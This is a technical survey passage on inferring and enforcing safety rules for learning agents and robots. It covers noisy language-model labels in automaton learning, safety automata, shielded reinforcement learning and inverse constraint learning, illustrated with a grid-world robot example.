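Repeating a question doesn't reliably correct a wrong answer. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, 30 times each. For several numbers, the model was wrong more than half the time. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote over 31 attempts is right about 13% of the time, and one over 101 attempts is right about 2% of the time.

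The CAPAL algorithm, which *CEDAR* also uses, compares the model's answers for many continuations of two traces. If the model mislabels 10% of traces independently, two traces that lead to the same state will receive different answers on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of continuations. CAPAL assigns the two traces to different states only if their disagreement exceeds this rate by a margin.

That test can hide a prohibition along with the errors. A wet robot and a dry one differ only on continuations that reach the charger before a drying tile. If these make up a tenth of the continuations, the expected disagreement is about 24%, and CAPAL will usually merge *Wet* with *Start* when its margin is above six percentage points. A correct counterexample can separate them again. The proof that CAPAL finds the right automaton assumes a teacher who always supplies a counterexample when one is needed, which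 a language model answering membership queries doesn't do.

### Artificial negatives from a log

Process mining reconstructs an organisation's procedures from the event logs of its computer systems. These logs record the steps people took but rarely the steps the system prevented, so process mining also has few negative examples. *Robust Process Discovery with Artificial Negative Events* (Goedertier, Martens and colleagues, 2009) generates negative examples from the log itself.

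At each position in each recorded sequence, the algorithm considers every event that did not happen there and looks for another sequence in which that event followed the same history. If it finds none, it records the event as forbidden at that point. The method assumes that the log is complete enough for an event's absence to be evidence that it is forbidden, although the method can allow for steps that may occur in either order.

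This procedure produces eight distinct negatives when applied to "charger" and "water, drying, charger". Four are correct: three forbid lava, one at each point before a charge, and the fourth forbids a charger straight after water. The other four forbid harmless behaviour, such as visiting a drying tile while dry or taking a second step in the water. Unlike the random failures used to train LATMOS, these negatives never contradict the demonstrations, but they don't separate dangerous events from unusual but harmless ones.

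A window setting controls how much history has to match. A short window makes false negatives less common, but it can miss prohibitions that depend on earlier events. Suppose plain tiles count as events, and the log contains "plain, plain, charger" and "water, plain, drying, charger". If the window reaches back only one event, the first sequence is enough to show that a charger can come third after a plain tile, so the algorithm doesn't mark "water, plain, charger" as forbidden. It does mark it as forbidden if the window covers the full history. Goedertier and colleagues used the full history in their experiments, which compared the method with four others on 34 artificial logs. They report that it coped well with noise and incomplete logs.

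Engineers can also use the artificial negatives to test a model when they have no real ones. Goedertier and colleagues score a model by averaging the share of recorded events it permits and the share of artificial negatives it forbids. The one-state automaton, which scored 100% on held-out successes, gets only 50% on this measure. But in the grid-world example, the correct automaton gets 75%, because it permits the four harmless events, while an automaton that accepts only the two demonstrations gets 100%.

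### Preferences between traces

People can also compare two traces without saying whether either is acceptable. A comparison is weaker evidence than a rejection, because someone who prefers "water, drying, charger" to "water, charger" may think charging while wet is forbidden or only slightly worse.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study this problem for numerical safety costs. A robot has to keep its average cost per episode, such as the cost of collisions, below a limit that it must learn from human judgements. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ as

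1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ(τ₁) − Ĉ(τ₂))),

where Ĉ is the estimated cost. The researchers also used labels that marked individual trajectories as safe or unsafe.

A model can rank every trajectory correctly by cost, and put each on the correct side of the limit, but still misjudge whether the robot's behaviour satisfies the constraint. Suppose the limit on average cost is 40, nine trajectories have a cost of 20 each, and a tenth has a cost of 300 because one collision led to several more. The average is 48, which is too high. If the model estimates the last cost as 60, the ranking and the labels are unchanged, but the estimated average is 24 and the robot's behaviour appears safe.

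Li, Ruan and Geng's correction adds a "dead zone" to the training objective, which pushes the estimated costs of unsafe trajectories further above the limit. They compared the two models on three simulated navigation tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows the true average cost of the resulting behaviour.

| Task | Limit | Standard model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
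| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The standard model broke the limit in all three tasks and earned slightly more reward each time. The dead zone has to be the right size, because too large a value made the robot overcautious, and the method assumes that people's judgements contain no errors. A reject state has no average cost to misjudge, but comparisons only rank traces, so an automaton learner that has nothing else still has to decide which of the less preferred traces to reject.

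Comparisons from people with different aims may help separate prohibitions from personal tastes. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty for unsafe steps. They prove that if the penalty exceeds twice the trajectory length times the largest personal reward for one step, everyone ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. For ten steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty has to exceed 20. A rule with a smaller penalty may be harder to distinguish from personal tastes. The learned reward also includes some of those tastes. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward was too high for the behaviour that group preferred.

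### Violations nobody thinks to label

Labelling written traces instead of executing them makes it safe to collect examples of violations, but the collection may still be incomplete. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that a finite number of membership labels is generally not enough to identify a language. Asking for labels on traces that the candidate automata classify differently yields more information per label, but it can't reveal a prohibition that every candidate lacks.

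Labels also can't help when an event has no symbol in the alphabet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that *CEDAR* can omit part of an instruction for this reason and still reach an accepting state, but they did not measure how often this happens.

People can often recognise a violation of a rule they hadn't thought of, which is the main advantage of showing them traces instead of asking for a specification. Someone who forgot to mention drying off may still object to the trace "water, charger" when they see it. But if they can then state the rule, labelling more violations one at a time is wasteful, because a safety rule supplies an unlimited number of negative examples at once.

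## Giving the learner a safety rule in advance

Watanabe and colleagues (2021) have a person write the prohibitions as a temporal-logic formula, and they use the demonstrations only to learn the goal and the demonstrator's preferences. The formula replaces individual negative examples. In the grid world, the drying rule forbids "water, charger", "water, water, charger" and every longer trace in which the robot charges while wet.

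A program turns the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that break a rule. Swapping its accepting and non-accepting states gives the safety automaton, which accepts every trace that breaks no rule. After the program removes the reject state, every remaining state is accepting, and a missing transition means a violation.

The grid world's safety automaton needs only two states, *Dry* and *Wet*. Water leads to *Wet* and a drying tile leads to *Dry*. Neither state has a transition for lava, and *Wet* has none for the charger. This automaton doesn't specify a goal, so it accepts the trace of a robot that never moves. The goal has to come from the demonstrations, and Watanabe and colleagues give two algorithms for combining it with the safety rule.

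### Post-processing

The first algorithm learns a probabilistic automaton in the usual way and then intersects it with the safety automaton. Each state of the result pairs a state q of the learned automaton with a state t of the safety automaton. The pair (q, t) has a transition on an event only if both q and t have one.

Removing forbidden transitions leaves probabilities that no longer add up to 1, so the algorithm rescales them. If p(q, σ) is the learned probability of event σ in state q, the new probability is

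p(q, σ) / N(q, t),

where N(q, t) is the sum of p(q, σ′) over all events σ′ that the rule permits in t.

In the two-state automaton from the merge-parameter experiment, for example, the initial state keeps all four probabilities when paired with *Dry*. When paired with *Wet*, it loses the charger transition, which had a probability of 0.12. Dividing the other probabilities by 0.88 gives 0.65 for a plain tile, 0.19 for water and 0.16 for a drying tile. The resulting automaton rejects "water, charger", so the intersection has restored a rule that merging had removed.

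The new probabilities in the wet state are less trustworthy because the learner had merged wet and dry states. Its frequencies combine wet and dry robots, and rescaling them cannot recover what the wet robots did. Watanabe and colleagues warn that the result may not accurately reflect the demonstrator's preferences.

### Pre-processing

The second algorithm applies the rule while it learns. It runs each demonstration through the safety automaton and tags every state of the prefix tree with the safety state reached at that point. It then merges two states only if they have the same tag and pass the learner's ordinary test.

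For the demonstrations "charger" and "water, drying, charger", the tree state *Wet* gets the tag *Wet*, and the other four get the tag *Dry*. The learner can't merge *Wet* with *Start*, however high the merge parameter is. It can still merge *Dried* with *Start*, which produces the three-state automaton that keeps the drying rule.

The proof that the final automaton never accepts a forbidden trace uses a simulation relation. This is a set of pairs (s, t), with s from the learned automaton and t from the safety automaton, that meets three conditions:

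1. The two initial states form a pair.
2. If (s, t) is a pair and the learned automaton can move from s to s′ on some event, the safety automaton can move from t to some t′ on the same event, and (s′, t′) is also a pair.
3. If (s, t) is a pair and s is accepting, so is t.

If such a relation exists, the safety automaton can match any run of the learned automaton event by event. The safety automaton therefore accepts every trace that the learned automaton accepts, so the learned language is a subset of the safe language.

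The relation initially pairs each tree state with its tag, and all three conditions hold as long as no demonstration breaks the rule. Merging two states with the same tag preserves the relation, because the safety automaton could already match every transition of both states from that tag. Some merges force the learner to merge the states that follow as well. The safety automaton is deterministic, so the same event from the same tag always leads to the same next tag. The states in these forced merges therefore also have equal tags, and the relation holds after every merge.

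### Measurements on five demonstrations

Watanabe and colleagues tested both algorithms on the five grid-world demonstrations with the merge parameter at 4, the setting at which the ordinary learner had lost the drying rule. Their formula forbids the robot from entering lava. It also forbids a wet robot from charging until it has visited the carpet or stayed out of the water long enough to dry. They set the waiting time to ten steps, although the printed formula requires eleven.

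| | Post-processing | Pre-processing |
|---|---|---|
| States | 13 | 5 |
| Average error in probabilities | 0.00165 | 0.0000742 |

The post-processed automaton is large, with 36 transitions, because the safety automaton has 12 states, 11 of which count the steps since the robot left the water. Intersection pairs all 12 with the learned automaton's initial state and adds one accepting state. Pre-processing includes only the safety states that the demonstrations reached.

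The error for post-processing is about 22 times as large as for pre-processing, which Watanabe and colleagues attribute to the removal of unsafe traces. The diagram of the pre-processed automaton supports this explanation. After water, that automaton gives another water tile a probability of 0.57, whereas rescaling the two-state automaton gives 0.19. Pre-processing keeps separate counts for wet robots, so it can record that they often cross several water tiles in a row.

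The two automata also permit different behaviour. The post-processed one accepts a run in which the robot gets wet, crosses 11 plain tiles and charges. The pre-processed one has too few states to count that far, so it requires a wet robot to visit the carpet. The demonstrations made it stricter than the written rule.

In a larger comparison, the researchers sampled demonstrations from a known automaton and used merge parameters of 0.6 and 5. Pre-processing consistently had the lowest error, followed by post-processing and then the ordinary learner. No pre-processed automaton violated the rule, as the proof implies.

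The 2021 paper describes pre-processing as faster than the alternatives. In the journal-length version of January 2026, however, Watanabe and colleagues call it slower when they discuss the results, then say in their conclusion that it significantly improves speed. The difference matters little for a task this small, because the ordinary learner needed less than 0.01 seconds for the five demonstrations.

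### Conditions for the guarantee

The proof covers only the safety rule that someone wrote. If an engineer writes the lava rule but forgets the drying rule, the safety automaton has a single state, so every state in the prefix tree gets the same tag and pre-processing allows the same merges as the ordinary learner. At a merge parameter of 4, the learned automaton again loses the drying rule.

A formula can also be weaker than the sentence it is meant to express. In the 2026 version, a robot mixes a cocktail and must not pour the third liquor before the first two. The printed formula is

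G(o₂ → X(¬o₀ ∧ ¬o₁)),

where G means "always", X means "next", and o₀, o₁ and o₂ are the three liquors. It only forbids pouring either of the first two immediately after the third. A robot could pour the third liquor first, pause for a step and then pour the others. The robot in the experiment still used the right order, presumably because the three demonstrations did.

The waiting time in the charging rule may have a similar cause. Watanabe and colleagues' logic has "next" and "always" but no "until", so it cannot express a ban on charging that lasts until the robot reaches a carpet, however long that takes. In the original task, a wet robot had to visit a drying tile, and waiting was not enough. Both algorithms use only the automaton, so an engineer could avoid the problem by supplying the two-state automaton directly.

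Pre-processing also requires demonstrations that obey the rule. If one contains "water, charger", the safety automaton has no transition for the last event, so the algorithm has no tag to assign. Post-processing would still give a safe automaton, but it would reject a demonstration it was learned from. The rule may be wrong, so the conflict is worth investigating before anyone deletes the demonstration.

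A sensor error can produce the same conflict. If a robot dries off but the detector misses the drying tile, a harmless episode is recorded as "water, charger". A missed water event during deployment is more dangerous, because the safety automaton stays in *Dry* and permits the wet robot to charge, and the trace shows no violation.

The guarantee doesn't cover the goal. In the small example, the four states tagged *Dry*, including *Start* and the two charged states, all have compatible tags. If the ordinary test also let the learner merge all four, the resulting automaton would obey both prohibitions but accept a run in which the robot never leaves its starting tile.

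### Penalties and ended episodes

An agent can still break a rule that its automaton contains. A planner with an accurate model can avoid forbidden transitions whenever the environment allows it, but a reinforcement learner has to discover which actions lead to them. Two common ways to discourage those actions are to end the episode after a violation and to subtract a penalty from the reward.

Manganaris and colleagues compared Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL), which learns separate estimates of reward and safety, with two baselines. One used a reward machine and ended the episode after a violation. The other, the Logical Options Framework, learned a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracted 1,000 from the reward for every step that broke a rule. They tested a simulated point mass, quadcopter and four-legged robot on five tasks, three of which included a forbidden region. The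 regions were not physical obstacles, so the agents could learn about them only from the task automaton's feedback.

The table gives the range of average success rates across robots and tasks. Each average covers five training runs with 16 test episodes each.

| Method | No forbidden region | Forbidden region |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode | 0–61% | 0–4% |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 76–100% | 0–15% |
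| ACQL | 84–100% | 60–100% |

The penalty baseline is the more informative of the two because it could reliably visit two subgoals in sequence, yet it succeeded in at most 15% of episodes when it had to reach one goal while avoiding one region. The method that ended episodes usually failed even without a forbidden region, so its low scores are weak evidence about safety. Manganaris and colleagues conclude that neither approach reliably kept agents out of forbidden regions, but the success rates alone cannot distinguish agents that entered a region from agents that never reached the goal.

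ACQL's safety signal is positive while the agent obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. The agent learns to predict the signal's lowest value over the rest of the episode, so a single future violation makes the prediction negative. A more conventional version of the method predicted the discounted sum of future violation costs instead. That version succeeded in 4.6% of episodes on the tasks with forbidden regions, compared with 75.4% for the version that predicts the minimum.

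Even ACQL failed in about a quarter of those episodes. Its convergence proof concerns the policy the agent would eventually reach in a finite environment. *RECREG* points out that ACQL gives no explicit safety guarantee during learning, and *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) makes the same criticism of shaping rewards with a temporal-logic rule. Violations during real-world training can damage the robot or force a person to intervene.

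### Blocking actions

A supervisor can instead remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, run a safety automaton alongside Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. At every step, the algorithm excludes any action that would take the automaton to a violation state. The agent then chooses from the remaining actions, either exploring or taking the one with the highest estimated value.

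Raman and colleagues' rules apply to sequences of actions, such as a ban on two consecutive left turns. The agent knows which action it is about to take, so the supervisor can enforce such a rule from the first episode without a model of the environment. In a simulated delivery task, the agent completed the task in about 95% of episodes near the end of training, when it still sometimes explored at random, and in all episodes once exploration stopped. They report no comparison with an agent that had only penalties. For rules about states, which would include lava and water, they use penalties instead.

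Some events are outside the supervisor's control. Let K̄ be the set of all permitted sequences and their beginnings. A supervisor can enforce exactly K̄ only if no uncontrollable event that can follow a sequence in K̄ produces a sequence outside K̄. When this condition fails, the supervisor has to impose a stricter rule. In one of the researchers' examples, a robot must deliver an item to a storage space within five steps of picking it up, but the space may be full and the machine that empties it may break down. The supervisor can enforce the five-step rule only by stopping the robot from picking anything up until the space is empty.

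The wind in the grid world creates the same problem. If a robot is directly above a lava tile, no action can stop the wind from pushing it in, so a strict supervisor must keep the robot off the tile above the lava. The drying rule is easier to enforce because, although the wind can make a robot wet, it can make the robot charge only if a charger is directly below.

### Limiting the risk

A strict supervisor may leave no route to the goal, so other methods block only actions whose risk exceeds a limit. These methods are called shields. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

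risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from s′. For history-dependent rules, s has to include the state of the safety automaton.

In their test, an agent crossed slippery tiles near lava and received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. The agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, despite the penalty. Agents with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 had only a few violations and earned high rewards early on.

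A limit on the risk of each action still lets risk accumulate over an episode. With a wind probability of 1/32, moving between adjacent tiles above lava has a risk of about 6%, assuming the robot then leaves as quickly as it can. A 10% limit permits that move every time, but a robot that walks along ten such tiles would have a 27% chance of ending up in the lava.

*RECREG* addresses this by setting a limit for each step and requiring the limits to add up to no more than the risk allowed for the episode. For a total of 10% over 20 steps, each step could have a limit of 0.5%. The method also trains a backup policy only to avoid violations. If the agent proposes an action that would exceed the step's limit even with the backup policy in control afterwards, the backup policy chooses a different action. The method also works with history-dependent rules, such as one in the video game Seaquest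 that required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Tracking that rule takes a 31-state automaton. The agent earned more reward than the baselines and had a low violation rate.

*RECREG* can guarantee that the risk stays within the limit from the first episode only if the environment's transition probabilities are known. Otherwise it must estimate them or the risk from experience, and it may allow unsafe actions while its estimates are poor. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these probabilities are seldom known in practice. Its shields use a range of possible probabilities, estimated from samples, and permit only policies that stay within the risk limit in the worst case. They are safe with high confidence rather than certainty, and they become less restrictive as more samples narrow the range.

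## Inferring forbidden states from shortcuts that experts decline

If nobody knows a safety rule, nobody can write it down, but demonstrations may still contain indirect evidence of it because they show which shortcuts the demonstrator did not take. Suppose an operator always steers a robot six tiles around a patch of floor to reach a charger, although the straight path across the patch is only four tiles. A likely reason for the two extra steps is that the patch is forbidden.

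Inverse constraint learning infers what is forbidden from higher-reward behaviour that experts could have chosen but did not. To identify that behaviour, the learner needs a nominal model, which describes the environment and the reward but omits the unknown prohibitions. For the grid world, the nominal model would include the map and a penalty for each step but treat lava as ordinary floor. The methods below look for unconditional prohibitions, such as the one on lava.

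Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a general model of cars that includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a speed limit might rule out anything above 100 km/h, and a particular engine might be unable to exceed 4 m/s². The driver never exceeds either limit in the demonstrations, so the learner can't tell which one is a rule and which is a physical limit of the car.

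### The maximum-entropy likelihood

The size principle gave absurd results earlier because it assumed that demonstrators choose evenly among all permitted traces. Scobee and Sastry instead use a maximum-entropy model, which describes a noisy expert who prefers higher rewards but doesn't always get the highest. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z,

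where R(ξ) is the total reward and Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all possible trajectories. The parameter β describes how consistently the expert pursues reward. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, which is the size principle's assumption, and as β grows the expert almost always takes the best route. Below, β is 1 unless stated otherwise.

Adding a set of constraints C removes the trajectories that violate it. The sum Z shrinks to Z(C), and every remaining trajectory becomes more probable by the same factor. For N independent demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_N that all obey C, the likelihood is

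P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ.

If any demonstration violates C, the likelihood is zero. Otherwise, the numerator doesn't depend on C, so the most likely set of constraints is the one that minimises Z(C), removing the most probability from the nominal model, without ruling out a demonstration. If C removes a share p of the probability, N demonstrations favour C over no constraint by a factor of 1/(1 − p)ᴺ.

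Suppose the reward is minus the number of steps. Three safe routes to the charger take six steps each, and a fourth route crosses a hazard in four. An expert who was free to cross would do so with probability

e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + 3e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.71.

Such an expert would avoid the hazard in five demonstrations in a row only 0.2% of the time, whereas an expert forbidden to cross it would always avoid it. Five demonstrations that avoid the hazard therefore favour a prohibition by about 500 to 1. The evidence is much weaker if the route through the hazard is no shorter than the others.

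| Steps on the hazard route | Chance that a free expert takes it | Odds for a prohibition after five clean demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 500 to 1 |
| 6 | 25% | 4.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.03 to 1 |

If the route through the hazard takes ten steps, the learner would need about 1,020 clean demonstrations to reach odds of 500 to 1. The same reasoning weakens the case for a ban on drying tiles, which the size principle supported by a factor of 742. If the only route over a drying tile takes nine steps, five demonstrations that avoid it favour a ban by a factor of only 1.09, because experts would have had little reason to take that route even if it were allowed.

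These odds depend heavily on β. For the four-step route, they fall to 25 to 1 at β = 0.5 and rise to about 2.6 million to 1 at β = 2. An engineer who overestimates how carefully people optimise will therefore be far too confident about the prohibitions.

The calculation also compares only two explanations, a prohibition and an expert whose reward is exactly that of the nominal model. An operator who goes around the patch out of habit, because the floor there is noisy, or because they can't steer well enough to cross it would produce the same demonstrations. In Li, Jain and colleagues' study, people moved a robot arm slowly and jerkily because of their joystick, and this kind of learner could infer that fast, smooth movement was forbidden.

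### A greedy search for constraints

If the learner may choose any set of constraints, the most likely set forbids every combination of state and action that the demonstrations don't contain. Suppose the five demonstrations happen to use only two of the three safe routes. If the learner has already forbidden the hazard, also forbidding the unused safe route raises the probability of each demonstration from 1/3 to 1/2, so the five together favour this false prohibition by 7.6 to 1.

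To avoid forbidding everything unseen, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time and stop when they no longer explain much. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as a type of terrain. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute how a noisy expert would behave in the model with the constraints chosen so far.
2. For each candidate, compute the probability that a trajectory of this expert would violate it at least once.
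3. Discard any candidate that a demonstration violates, and choose the one with the highest probability from those that remain.
4. Add this constraint if it brings the model's predictions closer to the demonstrations by more than a set threshold, and otherwise stop.

Step 4 measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which MDI also uses to decide on merges. A constraint that removes a share p of the current probability reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p). With Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, the algorithm adds a constraint only if p is above 9.5%. It would therefore forbid the four-step hazard route, which has 71% of the probability, but not the ten-step one, which has 0.6%. More demonstrations wouldn't change this decision, even though 1,000 clean ones would raise the odds in favour of forbidding the ten-step route to about 440 to 1.

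More demonstrations help prevent false prohibitions. If each route has its own cell and experts use the three safe routes equally often, five demonstrations have a 38% chance of missing at least one of them. The algorithm would then forbid the missed route, because that route has at least a third of the remaining probability. With 20 demonstrations, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

Choosing one constraint at a time can miss the best combination, but only by a limited amount. Scobee and Sastry prove that after choosing i constraints, the algorithm has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i constraints could remove. This fraction is at least 75% for two constraints and never falls below 63% for any number.

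### Tests on a grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and its reward is minus the distance travelled. The true rules forbid certain cells, certain actions and a feature. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm selected a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then state constraints, all correct.

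The method did not infer that moving diagonally up and to the left was also forbidden. An agent whose goal lies to the right would rarely make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. The omission does no harm on this task, but if the goal were in the top-left corner, an agent planning with the learned constraints would have good reason to use the forbidden move.

The threshold had to balance two kinds of error. Lower values made the algorithm accept more false constraints, especially when it had little data. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely, but many of its constraints were wrong.

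The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot square and learned the nominal reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm marked enough of the central obstacle's cells as forbidden to make the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells outside the obstacle. Lowering the threshold would have added the missing cells, perhaps along with more false ones.

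Both tests depended on demonstrations that contained no violations. If one volunteer had stepped on the obstacle, the algorithm could not have forbidden that cell, no matter how consistently the other 15 avoided it.

Randomness in the environment is also a problem, because the likelihood formula is exact only for deterministic environments. In the grid world, when a robot walks directly above lava, there is a 1/32 chance that the wind pushes it in. If the team discards those episodes, the data will have about 3% too few walks past the lava, even though walking there is allowed. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry propose a correction that removes the same share of episodes from the model's predictions, so that it predicts the selected demonstrations rather than the expert's full behaviour.

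### Which forbidden states a learner can identify

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) makes the stronger assumption that the expert's route is the most efficient one the rules allow. Any more efficient route that the robot could physically take must then break a rule. The method generates such routes by randomly altering the demonstrated one. It then looks for sets of forbidden cells such that every demonstration avoids them all and every more efficient route crosses at least one.

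They illustrate the benefit on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before the first demonstration, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) maps are possible. The table shows how many remain consistent with the data.

| Demonstrations | Maps left using only the demonstrated cells | Maps left using cheaper routes too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

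It is impossible to tell which of the last three maps is correct, because they differ on two cells and no task on this grid has a shorter route that passes through only one of those cells.

A shortcut that the expert declines shows that at least one of its cells is forbidden, but not which one. The learner can be certain that a particular cell is forbidden only if every other cell on the route is known to be safe. The robot would therefore enter that cell from a safe cell and leave it for another. Chou and colleagues conclude that if a robot moves at most a distance Δx per step, a learner can be certain only about forbidden states within Δx of the forbidden region's edge. For continuous movement, it can be certain only about states on the boundary itself.

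An unidentified interior would be harmless if the learner knew the whole outer layer, because the robot can't reach the interior without first landing in that layer. But the learner may not find the whole layer. For example, when demonstrators minimize path length, no shorter route touches a long straight edge at just one point, so cells along the edge remain uncertain. Chou and colleagues fill such gaps by preferring smooth regions. With this preference, their method recovered the U-shaped region exactly in a larger test, but it no longer guarantees that every cell it marks is forbidden.

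Describing a constraint by a suitable feature can make it much easier to infer. In another test, a robot crossed hilly ground and had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. The method learned which slopes were forbidden rather than which places, and it recovered the limit exactly from a single demonstration.

Fewer routes can be ruled out if the expert is not assumed to be optimal. If the expert's route may cost up to 50% more than the best permitted one, a six-step demonstration only proves that routes of fewer than four steps are forbidden, so the four-step route across the hazard might be allowed. For human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe if it cost less than 90% of the demonstrated one, and lowered the probability that it was unsafe steadily to zero as the costs became equal. The learned map had the largest error of all their experiments, which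 they expected because some routes would be mislabeled.

### Learning shared rules from several tasks

Checking cells one by one becomes impractical when a robot has many joints and its state varies continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of forbidden cells with a neural network that estimates whether each state and action is permitted. The method alternates between training an agent to earn reward under the network's current constraints and adjusting the network to raise its scores for the expert's behaviour relative to the agent's. If the agent keeps taking a shortcut that the expert never takes, the network gradually learns to classify it as forbidden.

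A flexible network can also learn to forbid everything the expert did not do. Anwar and colleagues discourage this with a term in the training objective that favours few constraints. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim, Swamy and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a lack of variety in the data. An expert doing a single task visits only a small part of the environment. If the agent explores more widely than the expert, the easiest way for a network to tell the two apart is to forbid every place that only the agent visits.

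Their remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but the same rules. For example, a household robot must not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The algorithm trains a separate policy for each task, then chooses the single constraint that best separates all the learned policies from all the experts. A state that looks forbidden in one task because no expert visited it becomes permitted once an expert visits it in another.

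Tasks also differ in how much an expert would gain by taking the hazard route. Five demonstrations provide almost no evidence of a prohibition when that route takes ten steps. But if another charger shortens it to four steps, five more demonstrations multiply the odds of a prohibition by about 500.

Kim and colleagues tested the method with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty of one for every step it spent inside them. The learner received expert demonstrations of ten tasks with different combinations of start and goal, and never interacted with the real maze. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have made more than half the tasks impossible. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed. The network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

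The policies matched the experts' performance and safety after one round of constraint learning, before the method had recovered the maze. Kim and colleagues regard matching the experts as the more realistic aim, because a robot can be safe on its usual tasks without knowing what is forbidden everywhere. Their condition for identifying the whole constraint requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must prevent each of those experts from earning more reward. For a grid with 81 cells and eight actions, that would be 648 policies.

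They also prove a weaker guarantee for new tasks drawn at random from the same distribution as the training tasks. With enough tasks and training, an agent using the learned constraint will on average break the rules little more than the experts do and earn nearly as much reward. The number of tasks required grows with the square of the episode length and the inverse square of the permitted error. Because the guarantee is an average, the agent can still behave badly on a rare task where a shortcut earns unusually high reward. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in the task distribution, such as moving every charger to the far side of the lava.

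### When failure is already inevitable

Even with varied demonstrations, a learner may forbid more than the rule does, because an expert must also avoid situations where a violation has become unavoidable. Suppose a robot is travelling towards lava at 2 m/s and can slow down by 1 m/s every second, so it needs 2 m to stop. If it is only 1.5 m from the lava, it hasn't broken the rule yet, but it will unless it can turn away.

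Control engineers call the states in which a failure has already happened the failure set. Its backward reachable tube also includes the states from which failure is inevitable under the worst possible disturbances, such as wind. In this example, the failure set is the lava, and the tube also includes being 1.5 m from the lava at 2 m/s.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a violation is unavoidable. An expert who obeys the rule never enters the tube, so forbidding all of it leaves the expert's best behaviour unchanged. No number of safe demonstrations can therefore show whether the rule covers the tube or only the failure set.

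The second part of the proof considers a learner that compares how often the expert and an unconstrained agent visit each state. For a state s, the best possible classifier gives the score

ln(agent's visits to s / expert's visits to s),

where visits are measured as probabilities. The unconstrained agent occasionally visits every state. The expert never enters the tube, so the score there is infinite. The proof assumes that the noisy expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube, so the score is finite everywhere else. The states with infinite scores are therefore exactly the backward reachable tube.

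Real experts don't visit every safe state, although several tasks together can cover more of them. The result is compatible with the limit that Chou and colleagues found because they asked which states a learner can use shortcuts to prove forbidden, whereas this classifier forbids whatever a wide-ranging expert never visits, including the interior of the lava.

Qadri and colleagues tested the prediction with two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. The more agile car could change its speed and turning rate about twice as much as the other. They trained a network with Kim and colleagues' method on about 200 combinations of start and goal for each car, and calculated the true tubes separately. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the constraint was larger for the less agile car. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations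 covered poorly.

A tube depends on how the robot moves, so a constraint learned from one robot may not suit another. A new robot that can slow down by 4 m/s every second needs only 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. It could safely be 1.5 m from the lava at that speed, but the constraint learned from the first robot forbids it. Similarly, a clumsy car may have to avoid a gap between two trees that a more agile car could pass through. If the gap is the only way to the goal, a constraint learned from the clumsy car will leave the agile car with no permitted route.

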